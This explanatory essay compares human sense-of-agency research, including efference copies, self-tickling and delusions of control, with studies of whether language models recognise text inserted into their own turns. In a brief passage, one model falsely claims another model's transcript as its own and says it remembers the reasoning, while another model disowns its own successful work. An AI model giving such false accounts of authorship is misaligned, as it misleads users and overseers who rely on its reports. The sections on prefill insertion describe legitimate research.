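# Human Sense of Agency and Choice Blindness as Models of How Language Models Recognise Their Own Text

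## Telling one's own actions and words from those of others

People can nearly always tell which movements, words and choices are their own. This ability comes with what psychologists call the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a related task. A conversation can contain text under the model's name that somebody else wrote, and a user can ask the model whether it wrote that text.

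An experimenter can test a person's sense of agency by having them press a key, sounding a tone a quarter of a second later, and asking, "Did you do that?" Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a similar question to Claude Opus 4.1, a language model made by Anthropic. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model replied that the word was an accident.

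### Fact, sense and judgment

In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) distinguishes several things that the question "Did you do that?" conflates. The *fact of agency* is who did what, for example that a person pressed a key and the press caused a tone. The *sense of agency* is the experience of the link between the action and the outcome. The *judgment of agency* is an explicit belief or report that one did, or did not, cause something. In the ideal case, a person acts, therefore feels in control of the outcome, and therefore judges herself responsible for it.

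The sense of agency is subject to two kinds of error. Some patients with psychosis have false positives, feeling that their thoughts and actions control events they cannot influence. More often, patients with psychosis have false negatives, experiencing their own thoughts and actions as the work of some outside force. False negatives also occur in anarchic hand syndrome, which follows damage to the middle of the frontal lobes. People with this syndrome make movements in response to objects around them and experience these movements as involuntary and not their own.

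Asking people whether they did something reveals only their judgment, and Haggard points out that the question sounds bizarre when nobody else could have done it. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of the sense of agency that they can measure without asking. In the best-known method, participants watch a rotating clock hand and report where it stood when they pressed a key or when they heard a tone. If the press caused the tone, they place the press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the interval between them seems shorter than it was. This effect disappears when the movement is passive.

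The sense of agency is distinct from the sense of ownership. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018) defines ownership as the feeling that a body part, feeling or thought is mine, as in "This is my hand". Agency is the feeling of having caused an action, as in "It must have been me who just pressed this button". When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the arm is still the patient's, but the doctor causes the movement. Something similar can happen with a language model's messages, but understanding how requires knowing how the model writes.

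### How a language model writes, and how others write in its place

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.1 and "bread" 0.00001. Software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps. Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, which is as much the model's own product as a likely one.

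At each token the model also computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which the computation at later tokens can use. This gives the model a kind of working memory beyond the visible text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) report that when a user asks a model trained as an assistant to think of a food, the model has largely settled on one before the first token of its answer, and its activations at the user's words already encode that choice.

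None of this requires the model to have written the text. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) uses the fact that a model ranks possible next tokens at every position in a passage, including passages it did not write. By the time it reads "bread", it has already computed how probable that word was, whoever wrote it.

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains the conversion. Each message has a role (usually "user", "assistant", or "system" for general instructions), and a template turns the list of messages into tokens, often with special markers showing where each role begins. An *assistant turn* is a part of the transcript labelled as the model's own words. The software that assembles the transcript will put this label on any text a developer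 supplies, whether or not the model wrote it.

A *prefill* is text that someone other than the model has placed in an assistant turn. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and the developer starts the assistant's message with a bracket and the field "name". The model then continues as though it had written that opening itself. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefills for controlling the output format, skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play. According to Anthropic's later *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward reject a prefill at the end of the conversation, where the model would have to continue it, but developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere.

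Safety researchers also use prefills to put a model into situations it would rarely reach by itself. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text in three places: the model's reasoning before its answer, roughly the first 25 words of the answer, and a complete earlier turn. After the fabricated turn, the user asks for one final answer, and the model has to reply in a conversation that already attributes to it a position it never took.

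A language model's activations depend on its weights and the tokens so far. If a developer inserts exactly the message the model would have sampled at that point in the conversation, the activations are the same, apart from rounding, as if the model had written it. The model then has no internal way to tell who wrote the message, a limit with no obvious human parallel. It can detect a prefill (text inserted as its own) only if the text, or its fit with what came before, differs in some way from what it would have produced.

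A reliable record of authorship therefore has to be kept outside the model, and some systems now have one. Anthropic describes a check for Claude Fable 5.2 that detects edits to earlier turns and returns an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, describes the version for Fable 5.1. That check can tie each block of the model's reasoning to the transcript before it, so replaying the block fails if someone has changed that transcript. Ordinary software runs the check and the developer receives the error, so the model gains no new ability to recognise its own words.

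The model receives a role label with each message, and this label can strongly affect whether it identifies the text as its own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message, so that only the label differed. In 13 of 25 models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of those 13 also answered correctly when asked who wrote the message. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the same text in a user or system message. No model answered correctly without this distinction in its activations. Li and colleagues then edited the activations of six of the seven, giving text in the assistant turn the values that the same text had as a user message. The rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or below.

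But the model need not have produced the text in these tests. "You wrote it" counted as correct if the words appeared in the model's turn. The tests therefore seem to measure ownership more than agency. The message belongs to the model in the way that a lifted arm belongs to a patient who did not lift it.

### Claiming and disowning text

Wang and colleagues define the fact of authorship more strictly. Text is the model's own if the current model naturally produced it in the current interaction, and foreign if someone supplied or modified it. A message pasted into the assistant turn is therefore foreign, however well it fits, and "I wrote that" is a mistake. This definition is closer to Haggard's fact of agency because it depends on who acted rather than on where the text appears.

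Language models, like people, can claim another's work as their own or fail to recognise work they did themselves. Wang and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a programming bug, fixed it and run a successful test. Asked whether it had generated the messages, Gemini said that it had and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such process to remember. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error. On similar programming tasks, it answered "not me" almost regardless of the author, and so denied producing most of its own successful work.

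Opus 4.6 shows why one has to count the two errors separately. A model that disowns everything will catch every prefill, and its score on foreign text alone would be perfect. Wang and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the mean of two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{“me”} \mid \text{own text}) + P(\text{“not me”} \mid \text{foreign text})\big)$$

A model that always answers "not me" is wrong on all of its own text and right on all foreign text, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 54.3% with a plain question and 86.3% when the question explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for. A score for how well a model recognises its own text therefore means little without the wording of the question.

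The patients' errors lie in what they experience, whereas Gemini's error is a false statement, a judgment of agency with perhaps no experience behind it. Li and colleagues leave subjective experience out of their study because no accepted test can establish it from outside, a limitation that affects every experiment of this kind. Researchers can still look for signals that do not depend on asking directly about agency, much as the clock method does for people. G. and Lindsey found one such signal in models trained as assistants, which concentrate their next-token probabilities on fewer candidates when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. This difference is a trace of recognition, but it is not enough to show a feeling of agency.

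### Three grades of analogy

The weakest comparison between people and language models is that both face the *same task*. Each is given an action or a piece of text and has to say whether it was theirs, while the experimenter knows the truth. This similarity is easy to arrange but establishes little, because a program trained to recognise an author's style could also do the task, even though it has no actions of its own to keep track of.

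People and models would resemble each other more closely if they showed the same pattern of successes and errors. Both might accept a substitute that resembles what they would have produced and reject one that does not, or both might claim good results more readily than bad ones. Behavioural experiments alone can settle whether they do, provided that they vary the same factors for both.

The strongest claim is that humans and language models use the same mechanism to judge whether an action or a piece of text is their own. According to one well-known theory, the brain uses a copy of the motor command, called an efference copy, to predict how a movement will feel, look or sound, and then compares the prediction with what happens. A model with the same mechanism would have to store some expectation of its next words before they appear, and consult it afterwards.

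A person and a language model could give the same answers about which words were their own, including the same mistakes, while using different information. Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide that it had not meant the inserted word "bread". It could reread the sentence, work out again what it would have said, and find that "bread" was improbable. Or it could check the intention it had formed at the time, if its activations still hold one. Suppose a model uses the first method, while a person playing the same word game compares each word with a prediction made while speaking. Both would disown "bread", accept an inserted word that happened to be the obvious reply, and disown a genuine slip of their own because it was so unlikely. Their answers could agree on every trial, even though only the person would be using information kept from the moment of speaking.

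*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) warns that systems can appear to share a mechanism because their reports are similar. Geiping, discussing earlier work on introspection, notes that a report about an internal state can also be accurate without depending on that state. In a simple case from Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" about another model's messages, but it cited a string of hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text, which is not evidence a person would use to disown a sentence.

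To separate the two routes, an experimenter must change the model's stored state without changing the text. If the model's verdict then changes, it was using the stored state. Lindsey did this for the inserted word "bread", and the model then accepted the word as intended. But one such result is not enough to explain a model's whole ability to recognise its own text, because G. and Lindsey found that the narrowing of next-token probabilities and the explicit report of a prefill rely on different mechanisms within a single model.

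How people recognise their own actions is also unsettled. Haggard says it is broadly accepted that prediction plays a key role, but adds that people also conclude "I did that" after the event, by the same reasoning they apply to things they had no part in. A model that rereads the conversation and works out what it would have said may resemble this after-the-fact reasoning fairly closely, though it is a poor match for the efference copy.

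## The comparator model and the efference copy

When a person's eyes move, the image of the room slides across each retina, much as it would if the room had moved, yet the room seems to stay still. The nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses the command that moves the eyes to predict how the image will shift. As Haggard describes the theory, the brain then subtracts the predicted shift from the visual input before the person becomes aware of that input.

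Two cases fit this explanation. Someone who presses gently on the side of one eye shifts the image without using the eye muscles. The brain has made no prediction to subtract, so the world seems to move (Medical Xpress, 2016). *Oculomotor proprioception and corollary discharge* describes the opposite case, a patient of Helmholtz's who was blind in one eye and had a paralysed muscle in the other. When the patient tried to look sideways, the eye stayed still but the world seemed to jump, because the command had produced a prediction of motion and there was no real motion to cancel it.

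Two groups independently turned this idea into a general account of animal movement. In Germany, von Holst and Mittelstaedt's *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950) distinguished *reafference*, the sensory input that an animal's own movements cause, from *exafference*, the input that comes from changes in the outside world. Flies turn to follow moving scenery. A fly that could not tell reafference from exafference would mistake its own turns for movement of the scenery and correct for them, so it could never turn. When experimenters twisted a fly's head by 180°, the fly circled without stopping.

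In *Neural basis of the spontaneous optokinetic response produced by visual inversion*, Sperry (1950) found similar behaviour in the southern swell-fish. After Sperry rotated one eye by 180° and blinded the other, the fish swam in forced circles. Sperry proposed that a command to move also sends a signal to the visual centres, which compensates for the coming shift of the image. He called this signal *corollary discharge*, which is essentially the same as the efference copy. With an inverted eye, the image shifts the wrong way, so the compensation increases the apparent motion.

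Circling is weak evidence for such a signal, though, because a simple feedback loop with its sign reversed would also make an animal circle. Mittelstaedt pointed out a year later that the fly's behaviour did not require a copy of the command. The case of the patient with the paralysed eye is harder to explain without such a copy, because neither the eye nor the image had moved.

### From motor command to attribution

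Chris Frith and colleagues later applied the same principle to the sense of agency. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, and Carruthers (2010), in *The case for the comparator model*, describe the parts of the resulting theory, the comparator model. For a person moving a cursor with a mouse, it works like this:

1. **Goal.** The person wants the cursor to move 10 cm straight up the screen.
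2. **Motor command.** An *inverse model* in the brain works backwards from the goal to the muscle commands that should achieve it.
3. **Efference copy.** The motor system sends the command to the muscles, and a copy of it stays inside the brain.
4. **Forward model.** This process works in the other direction, from the copied command to its likely consequences.
5. **Predicted feedback.** The forward model produces a prediction of where the hand and cursor will go and how the movement will feel. The brain can compare this prediction with the goal before the hand has moved, and adjust the command if necessary.
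6. **Comparison.** Signals arrive from the eyes, skin and muscles, and a comparator subtracts them from the prediction.
7. **Attribution.** If the two match, the person feels that she moved the cursor. If they do not, the movement seems to have some other cause.

The prediction error $e$ is the predicted feedback $\hat{s}$ minus the actual feedback $s$:

$$e = \hat{s} - s$$

Suppose the forward model predicts that the cursor will end up 10 cm above its starting point, at (0, 10). If the cursor moves as commanded, the actual feedback is also (0, 10) and the error is (0, 0). If an experimenter has secretly rotated the cursor's path by 15° clockwise, the same hand movement takes the cursor to (10 sin 15°, 10 cos 15°), or about (2.6, 9.7). The error is then (−2.6, 0.3), and the cursor is about 2.6 cm from its predicted position.

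People accept movements as their own even when the error between predicted and actual feedback is quite large, so a match cannot require an error of exactly zero. Carruthers describes an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod in which participants drew a straight line with a mouse while a screen hid their hand and the computer bent the line to one side. Participants compensated on every trial by moving the hand in a different direction, but they reported the distortion only when it reached 15° or more. They corrected for a 10° distortion, which would put the cursor 1.7 cm off target in the example above, without being able to report it. In a study by Farrer and colleagues, participants accepted feedback as undistorted on 21.9% of trials even when the rotation was 25°.

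The brain therefore seems to use small errors to guide the hand without making the person aware of them. Adding a threshold would repair the comparator model, so that a movement feels foreign only if the error is large enough, but Blakemore and colleagues noted that nobody knew exactly where this threshold lay. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants also got the straight line they wanted, so they may have felt in control because the result matched their goal.

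Tones make a cleaner test because people cannot correct a tone while it plays. In experiments by Sato and Yasuda, which Carruthers reviews, participants first learned which of two buttons produced which tone. They then pressed a button and rated from 0 to 100 whether they had produced the tone that followed. Their ratings were 100 when the expected tone came on time and significantly lower when the tone was different or late.

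Sato and Yasuda also produced the opposite error. Participants had to press a button after a signal, but the button no longer did anything. The computer played the tone by itself, after that participant's usual reaction time. When participants happened to press at their usual time, they tended to claim the tone as their own. The comparator model predicts this, since the tone matched the prediction even though the press had not caused it.

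### Self-tickling and sensory attenuation

People rate a touch on the palm as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant when they produce it themselves than when a robot delivers the same touch. Researchers call this *sensory attenuation*. The comparator model explains it by the same subtraction that makes the room appear still when the eyes move. But moving one hand might dull sensation in the other without any prediction.

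Blakemore and colleagues describe an experiment that separates these explanations. Participants moved a robotic arm with the left hand, and a second, foam-tipped arm reproduced the movement across the right palm. The experimenters secretly delayed the second arm by 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The left hand made the same movement each time and the right palm received the same stroke, but the touch felt more tickly as the delay grew. It also felt more tickly when the experimenters altered the path of the foam relative to the hand. A general dulling of touch during movement cannot explain these results, because the attenuation depended on the touch matching the movement in time and position.

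The same team looked for the source of the prediction by scanning six volunteers. The volunteers stroked their left palm with a foam-tipped rod, moved the rod without touching the palm, had an experimenter stroke the palm with it, or rested. This design let the researchers subtract the effects of movement alone and touch alone. Areas of the cortex that process touch responded less to self-produced touch than to the experimenter's touch. Part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, was less active when a movement produced a touch than when it did not. *The cerebellum is involved in predicting the sensory consequences of action* (2001) reported a later experiment in which the touch was delayed. Activity in another part of the cerebellum increased as the delay grew longer, as one would expect of a prediction error.

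The cerebellum's anatomy also makes it a plausible comparator. According to Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021), in *The Forward Model*, it receives copies of motor commands from the cortex as well as sensory signals from the body. But the imaging evidence is not entirely consistent. *The neural network of sensory attenuation* (2024), a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, found more activity in the right anterior cerebellum for self-generated than for external stimuli, whereas the six-person study had found less. Part of this difference may come from activity related to the movement itself, which the six-person study subtracted out.

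In *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) advise against treating sensory attenuation as a single process or as a specific marker of agency. They accept that prediction contributes to the effect, but they point to studies in which general expectations or interpretation after the event may also contribute.

None of the participants in the tickling experiment noticed the delays, although their ratings changed with the length of the delay. The comparator apparently detected an error, but this does not mean that anyone felt less responsible for the touch. The experiment is good evidence that the brain predicts the effects of movement, but much weaker evidence that these predictions produce the sense of agency.

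A study by Van Doorn, described in Discover magazine, tried to make people feel their own touch as somebody else's. A participant and an experimenter held a rod that stroked both their palms, while the participant wore goggles showing the experimenter's point of view. The participant's hand then seemed to belong to the experimenter. Current theory led Van Doorn to expect that participants could now tickle themselves, but they could not, even when the video was delayed. This result may be less damaging to the comparator model than it seems, because the participant still issued the motor command and the touch still arrived at the time predicted from that command, whatever the participant believed about whose hand it was.

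### Delusions of control

In *delusions of control*, people with schizophrenia disown their movements. Blakemore and colleagues quote one patient: "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." The movement is usually the one the patient intended, unlike in anarchic hand syndrome.

Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Explaining the symptoms of schizophrenia*, attributed these delusions to a failure to derive predictions from the forward model. The patient knows what he intends and that his arm has moved. But he is not aware of the predicted movement, so he does not experience starting it, and because he lacks an accurate prediction, the sensations feel as strong as if someone else had caused them.

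If this explanation is right, patients with such symptoms should be able to tickle themselves. Blakemore and colleagues tested this in patients with schizophrenia or mood disorders. Those who had delusions of control or heard voices rated their own touch just as tickly, intense and pleasant as the experimenter's. Patients without these symptoms showed the usual attenuation, whatever their diagnosis. Shergill, Samson and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia*, reached a similar result with a different task, in which people press with one finger to match a force they have just felt. Healthy people press too hard because a force they produce themselves feels weaker. This error was smaller in patients with schizophrenia.

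An earlier experiment by Frith and Done found a comparable problem in the control of movement. Participants fired a virtual gun with a joystick, and the screen hid the bullet for the first two seconds. Patients with delusions of control made no more errors overall than other participants, but they were less likely to correct an error while the bullet was hidden. They seemed to need visual feedback to know which movement they had made.

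Other findings go the opposite way. Daprati and colleagues asked patients to move a hidden hand while watching either that hand or an experimenter's on a screen. Patients with delusions of control claimed the experimenter's hand more often than other people did, mostly when it made the same movement as their own, although people who disown their actions might be expected to say "not mine" too often. Carruthers suggests that missing predictions could cause both the disowning and the false claims. Without predictions, patients have less information about their own movement to compare with the movement on the screen, so they overlook small differences. Leptourgos and Corlett (2020), in *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, discuss the different possibility that prediction is weak and patients compensate by relying more on what they perceive after the action.

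The more plausible fault in the forward model is that its predictions are imprecise, since a complete failure would give patients serious trouble controlling their movements. Leptourgos and Corlett summarise a study of 20 patients with schizophrenia, who gave more variable estimates of where they had pointed. Those whose estimates varied most without visual feedback had more severe delusions of control.

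A clear fault in prediction could make an active movement feel passive, but Frith (2005) acknowledges in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* that this does not explain why the patient attributes the movement to another agent. Blakemore and colleagues add a second fault, in the patient's beliefs, which leads to an irrational interpretation of the strange sensation. The model is even less convincing for patients who believe that someone has put thoughts into their heads. Thinking moves no muscles, and *Agency and Anxiety* questions whether an efference copy could be involved at all.

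### Does intentional binding measure agency?

Researchers call the shortening of the perceived interval in Haggard's clock method *intentional binding*. They calculate it by comparing each estimate with the corresponding estimate from a control condition, in which participants either press the key without causing a tone or hear a tone without pressing. If the tone follows the press by 250 milliseconds, a participant might place the press 15 milliseconds later than in the control condition and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, which shortens the perceived interval to 190 milliseconds.

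The main reason to connect binding with agency is that binding is absent when movements are passive. Leptourgos and Corlett also report that when experimenters made the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse to the brain, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart in time than they were. Coercion weakens binding too, even though the participant still makes the movement.

But binding also changes for reasons that have little to do with the motor command. Nezu and colleagues cite evidence that changing people's beliefs about what caused the tone is enough to change binding. A meta-analysis that Haggard discusses found binding when people merely watched someone else act, though significantly less than for their own voluntary movements. Some of the effect may therefore come from seeing one event as the cause of another, regardless of who acted.

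Binding depends on what happens after an action as well as on prediction. Moore and Haggard varied how often a tone followed a keypress. When a tone usually followed, participants perceived the press as later even on trials without one, so the shift must have come from expecting the tone. When tones were less likely, participants perceived the press as later only if a tone sounded, so the tone changed the perceived time of a press that had already happened.

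Patients with schizophrenia show stronger binding than healthy people, although some of them feel that they do not control their actions. Binding and explicit ratings of agency can also diverge in healthy people. Nezu and colleagues reconcile the two measures by suggesting that binding may reflect an immediate feeling of control, and ratings a later judgment that draws on beliefs and context. This is reasonable, but it makes binding hard to interpret by itself. The difference between active and passive movement is good evidence that voluntary action affects the perception of time, but the size of the effect in a given person does not reliably indicate how much agency that person feels.

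### How can a perfect match produce a feeling?

Haggard raises a more basic problem for the comparator model. When an action goes exactly as predicted, the prediction error is zero, so the comparator has no output. It is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of agency. People also enjoy the results of their actions rather than cancelling them out. Someone who cooks a soufflé still tastes it, and may have cooked it for that reason.

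Attenuation does not necessarily remove a sensation. People still feel their own hand on their palm, only less strongly. A prediction error of zero is a harder problem for the comparator model, because a person who sits still, predicts no movement and feels none also has an error of zero, yet she does not feel that she has done anything. An error of zero can indicate agency only if something else in the brain registers that a command went out.

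Carruthers's version of the model avoids the problem by having the comparator detect matches. When the predicted and actual feedback represent the same movement, the comparator signals a match, and this signal produces the sense of agency. The brain-imaging research that Welniarz and colleagues review offers some support for this. Disrupted agency is associated with activity around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, while intact agency is associated with activity in other areas, including the insula, the cerebellum and areas that prepare movement. A feeling of agency therefore seems to involve more than the absence of a mismatch signal. But some of these areas are active in any voluntary movement, so their activity does not show that the brain has a match detector.

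Blakemore and colleagues propose that people are normally aware of the predicted consequences of a movement, and are unaware of the later comparison as long as they achieve what they wanted. In an experiment by Libet, participants reported that they had begun to move about 80 milliseconds before they actually did, too early for any feedback. Some people who have lost a limb also feel that they can still move it. On this account, the motor commands still generate predictions, and the person experiences the predicted movement. The feeling often fades as the forward model adapts to the absence of movement.

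This reply gives the feeling of agency a positive source, but the comparison now matters mainly when something goes wrong. That may be close to ordinary experience. Welniarz and colleagues point out that people seldom wonder whether they are the author of an action until something unexpected happens, such as a neighbour bumping into them while they are writing. The comparator would then explain how people lose the sense of agency better than how they gain it.

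Carruthers defends a role for feedback in the sense of agency. Libet's participants gave their reports afterwards, so they may have added the sense of agency to an earlier moment only then. Carruthers also discusses I.W., who lost the sense of touch and of limb position after a viral infection and has to watch his hands to control most movements. I.W. retold the story of a cartoon while a screen hid his hands. He made 14 gestures in 20 seconds, and only then announced that he was starting to use his hands. With no feedback from his hands, he apparently had no sense of agency over the gestures. Carruthers warns that the result may not apply to actions such as reaching, which I.W. cannot perform without looking.

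Phantom limbs are harder for Carruthers to explain, because a missing arm sends no feedback. The suggested answer is that the brain mistakes other signals for feedback from the arm. For example, one patient who was touched on the cheek also felt a touch on his missing thumb. Such mistakes might explain false sensations of touch, but Carruthers admits that false sensations of movement still need an explanation.

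Each of these repairs changes the model slightly. Visual feedback seems to outweigh feedback from the hand in the line-drawing experiment, but an unexpected tone reduces the sense of agency even though everything the participant sees is normal. Carruthers concedes that the comparator model has no way to predict which kind of feedback will matter in a given task. In the main rival theory Carruthers considers, by Synofzik and colleagues, the brain weights different cues according to the situation. Carruthers still prefers the comparator model, arguing that a theory with freely adjustable weights might fit any result and so be impossible to test.

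## Matching an outcome to a goal, and inferring authorship afterwards

In the comparator model, a person's goal only determines the motor command. The brain then compares what happens with a prediction made from that command. But people can usually also tell whether they got what they wanted. Someone who presses a switch to turn on a light and sees it come on might feel responsible simply because she got what she wanted.

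Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) defend this simpler explanation in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*. They start from *ideomotor theory*, the theory that people learn what effects their movements have and later produce a movement by thinking of its effect. They propose that the brain also compares the wanted effect with the feedback, and that a match produces the sense of agency. Their account needs neither an efference copy nor a forward model. It would also be easier to reproduce in a language model, because users often state the goal in their request, and the language model can compare a finished text with that request whoever wrote it.

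### An experiment with false feedback

Goal matching and the comparator model usually make the same prediction, because people usually want the result that their movement is about to produce. Schreiner and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 16 participants, in which the predictions differed.

Participants moved an invisible cursor on a screen with a pen and graphics tablet. A cloak hid their arm. On each of 480 trials, one of four rectangles at the edges of the screen lit up, and the participant tried to hit it with one fast, straight movement. The rectangle then turned green for a hit or red for a miss. On a random half of the trials, the computer showed the wrong colour if the cursor had landed in a zone on or near the target. After some trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 (no control) to 100 (full control).

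Suppose a participant narrowly misses and the rectangle turns green. A forward model using that movement's command should have predicted a miss, so the comparator model implies a weak sense of agency. The participant wanted green and got it, so goal matching implies a strong one. The two theories' predictions also differ for a miss followed by red.

| Movement | Colour shown | Comparator model predicts | Goal matching predicts |
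|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High rating | High rating |
| Hit | Red | Low rating | Low rating |
| Miss | Green | Low rating | High rating |
| Miss | Red | High rating | Low rating |

In the first experiment, the computer gave false feedback only for misses up to 40 pixels from the target. Schreiner and colleagues widened this zone in the second experiment, in case small misses were too hard to predict. They also asked for the rating straight after the colour appeared, so that a prediction would have less time to fade.

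Goal matching predicts higher ratings after green than after red, while the comparator model predicts higher ratings after true feedback than after false feedback. The ratings mostly followed the colour, as goal matching predicts.

| Experiment and distance of misses | Green minus red (points) | True minus false feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First, up to 40 pixels | 20.8 | −3.7 |
| Second, up to 40 pixels | 38.5 | 1.2 |
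| Second, 40 to 80 pixels | 35.9 | 9.3 |
| Second, 80 to 120 pixels | 38.4 | 13.7 |

These differences are twice the coefficients that Schreiner and colleagues report (10.41 and −1.87 for the first experiment), because they coded the two sides of each comparison as +1 and −1. They also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model accounts for the data than another. All four favoured goal matching by a factor of more than 10⁹².

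### Could participants have predicted their misses?

Schreiner and colleagues argue that the comparator model would be almost impossible to refute if its defenders could assume that the forward model is too imprecise to tell a hit from a near miss. They add that such poor predictions could hardly be a reliable basis for feeling in control. They also found strong evidence that the distance of a miss did not affect the ratings once they had taken the colour into account (a Bayes factor of 0.07).

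This reply is weaker than it looks. The tablet's dimensions imply that even the widest misses in the table were only about 10° to 14° from the centre of the target. In the line-drawing experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod, participants did not report distortions below 15°. The advantage of true feedback also grew as the misses became larger, as one would expect if predictions begin to matter once an error is big enough. The test of distance could easily fail to detect this because, according to the comparator model, a larger miss should lower the rating after green and raise it after red, and these changes would tend to cancel out when the test looks for a single effect of distance.

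There is also no independent evidence that participants registered their misses. Schreiner and colleagues gave them a second movement task to see whether they slowed down after an error, as people often do, but found no slowing. Participants missed on 69% of trials in the first experiment and 76% in the second, so errors may have been too common to slow them down. Even so, the colour affected the ratings nearly three times as much as the truth of the feedback did for the widest misses. The experiments are strong evidence that the goal matters, but they do not rule out a smaller contribution from prediction.

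One could also object that participants never saw the cursor move, so the comparator may have lacked the feedback it needs. Schreiner and colleagues reply that researchers already apply the comparator model to keypresses that produce tones, where there is also no continuous movement to watch. A visible cursor would also have made the experiment harder to interpret, because participants who saw it miss the target would have failed to get part of what they wanted, and goal matching could then have explained a low rating too.

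Participants might also have learned from the false feedback that slightly wrong movements were right, so that their forward models came to predict green for a near miss. If so, their movements should have varied more in the second experiment, where the computer accepted much larger misses. Schreiner and colleagues found no clear increase in variability, but they concede that the evidence is inconclusive (Bayes factor of 0.38).

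One of Sato and Yasuda's experiments with buttons and tones suggests that goals and predictions both affect the sense of agency. Participants sometimes pressed the wrong button, and their sense of agency was lower when the tone was not the one they had intended. But it also fell when the wrong button produced a tone other than its usual one, which suggests that they had predicted the tone from the button they pressed. Schreiner and colleagues object that Sato and Yasuda excluded errors the participants had not noticed. Participants may have overlooked exactly those errors in which the wrong button produced the tone they wanted.

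Studies with visible movement disagree about whether people's sense of control depends more on reaching the goal or on the movement following their commands. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these studies. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants used keys to steer a dot to a target, and the computer sometimes ignored commands that would have taken it the wrong way. Under some conditions, participants felt more in control with this help, although the dot followed fewer of their commands. In Metcalfe and Greene's experiment, participants moved a cursor towards falling targets, and the experimenters disturbed the cursor on some trials and registered false hits on others. By contrast, these participants' ratings of control varied more with how well the cursor followed their hand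 than with the number of hits.

Kumar and Srinivasan's results may help reconcile these findings. When participants reached the goal, their ratings did not depend on how well they had controlled the movement, but when they failed, they relied more on whether what they saw matched what they had done. Success may therefore be enough for people to claim an outcome, and they may look for other evidence when they fail.

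### Success and self-serving bias

*Self-serving bias* is the tendency to credit oneself with good outcomes and blame bad ones on something else. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could explain their results as well as goal matching does, because a hit both matched the participants' goal and counted as a success. An experimenter would have to vary goal matching and success independently to tell the two explanations apart, for example by asking people to aim for an unpleasant sound or rewarding them for an accidental miss. It is just as hard to tell which explanation applies when a language model claims successful work as its own.

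Older experiments show that success strongly affects people's feeling of control, even when they have no control. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, describe a study by Langer and Roth in which participants predicted the outcomes of a chance event. Those who had many early successes tended to think they controlled it. Jenkins and Ward found that people also felt more control over a successful outcome when it occurred more often.

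Wegner and Wheatley explain these results without assuming that people want to flatter themselves. People usually imagine success when they attempt something, so a success matches what they imagined and a failure does not. This would also explain why depressed people, who think of success less often, are less likely to overestimate their control. If they are right, self-serving bias comes partly from matching outcomes to prior thoughts, so the bias is even harder to separate from goal matching.

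### Inferring authorship from one's thoughts

Wegner and Wheatley's explanation is part of a broader theory they call *apparent mental causation*. They imagine a person who looks at a tree branch on a windless day, thinks it is about to move, and sees it move. If this happens again, she will begin to feel that she is moving it. They argue that people likewise experience their own actions, such as moving an arm, as willed because they have a thought about the action, notice the action, and infer that the thought caused it.

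They propose three conditions for this inference:

- **Priority.** The thought must come shortly before the action. Wegner and Wheatley estimate the maximum gap at somewhere between 3 seconds, roughly how long the mind stays on one view of an ambiguous figure, and 30 seconds, roughly how long people remember an item without rehearsing it. Someone who absently drives to work on a day off has no such thought, and feels little sense of having willed the trip.
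- **Consistency.** The thought must fit the action. A dowser's small wrist movements make a forked stick jerk in ways that are hard to foresee. The jerk matches nothing the dowser had in mind, so the stick seems to move by itself.
- **Exclusivity.** The thought must seem to be the only cause. Wegner and Fuller asked students to answer easy yes-or-no questions on behalf of a partner, whose fingers rested on theirs and whose slight movements they were supposed to sense. The partner could not hear the questions. The students answered 87% of them correctly, yet gave the partner 37% of the credit for the answers.

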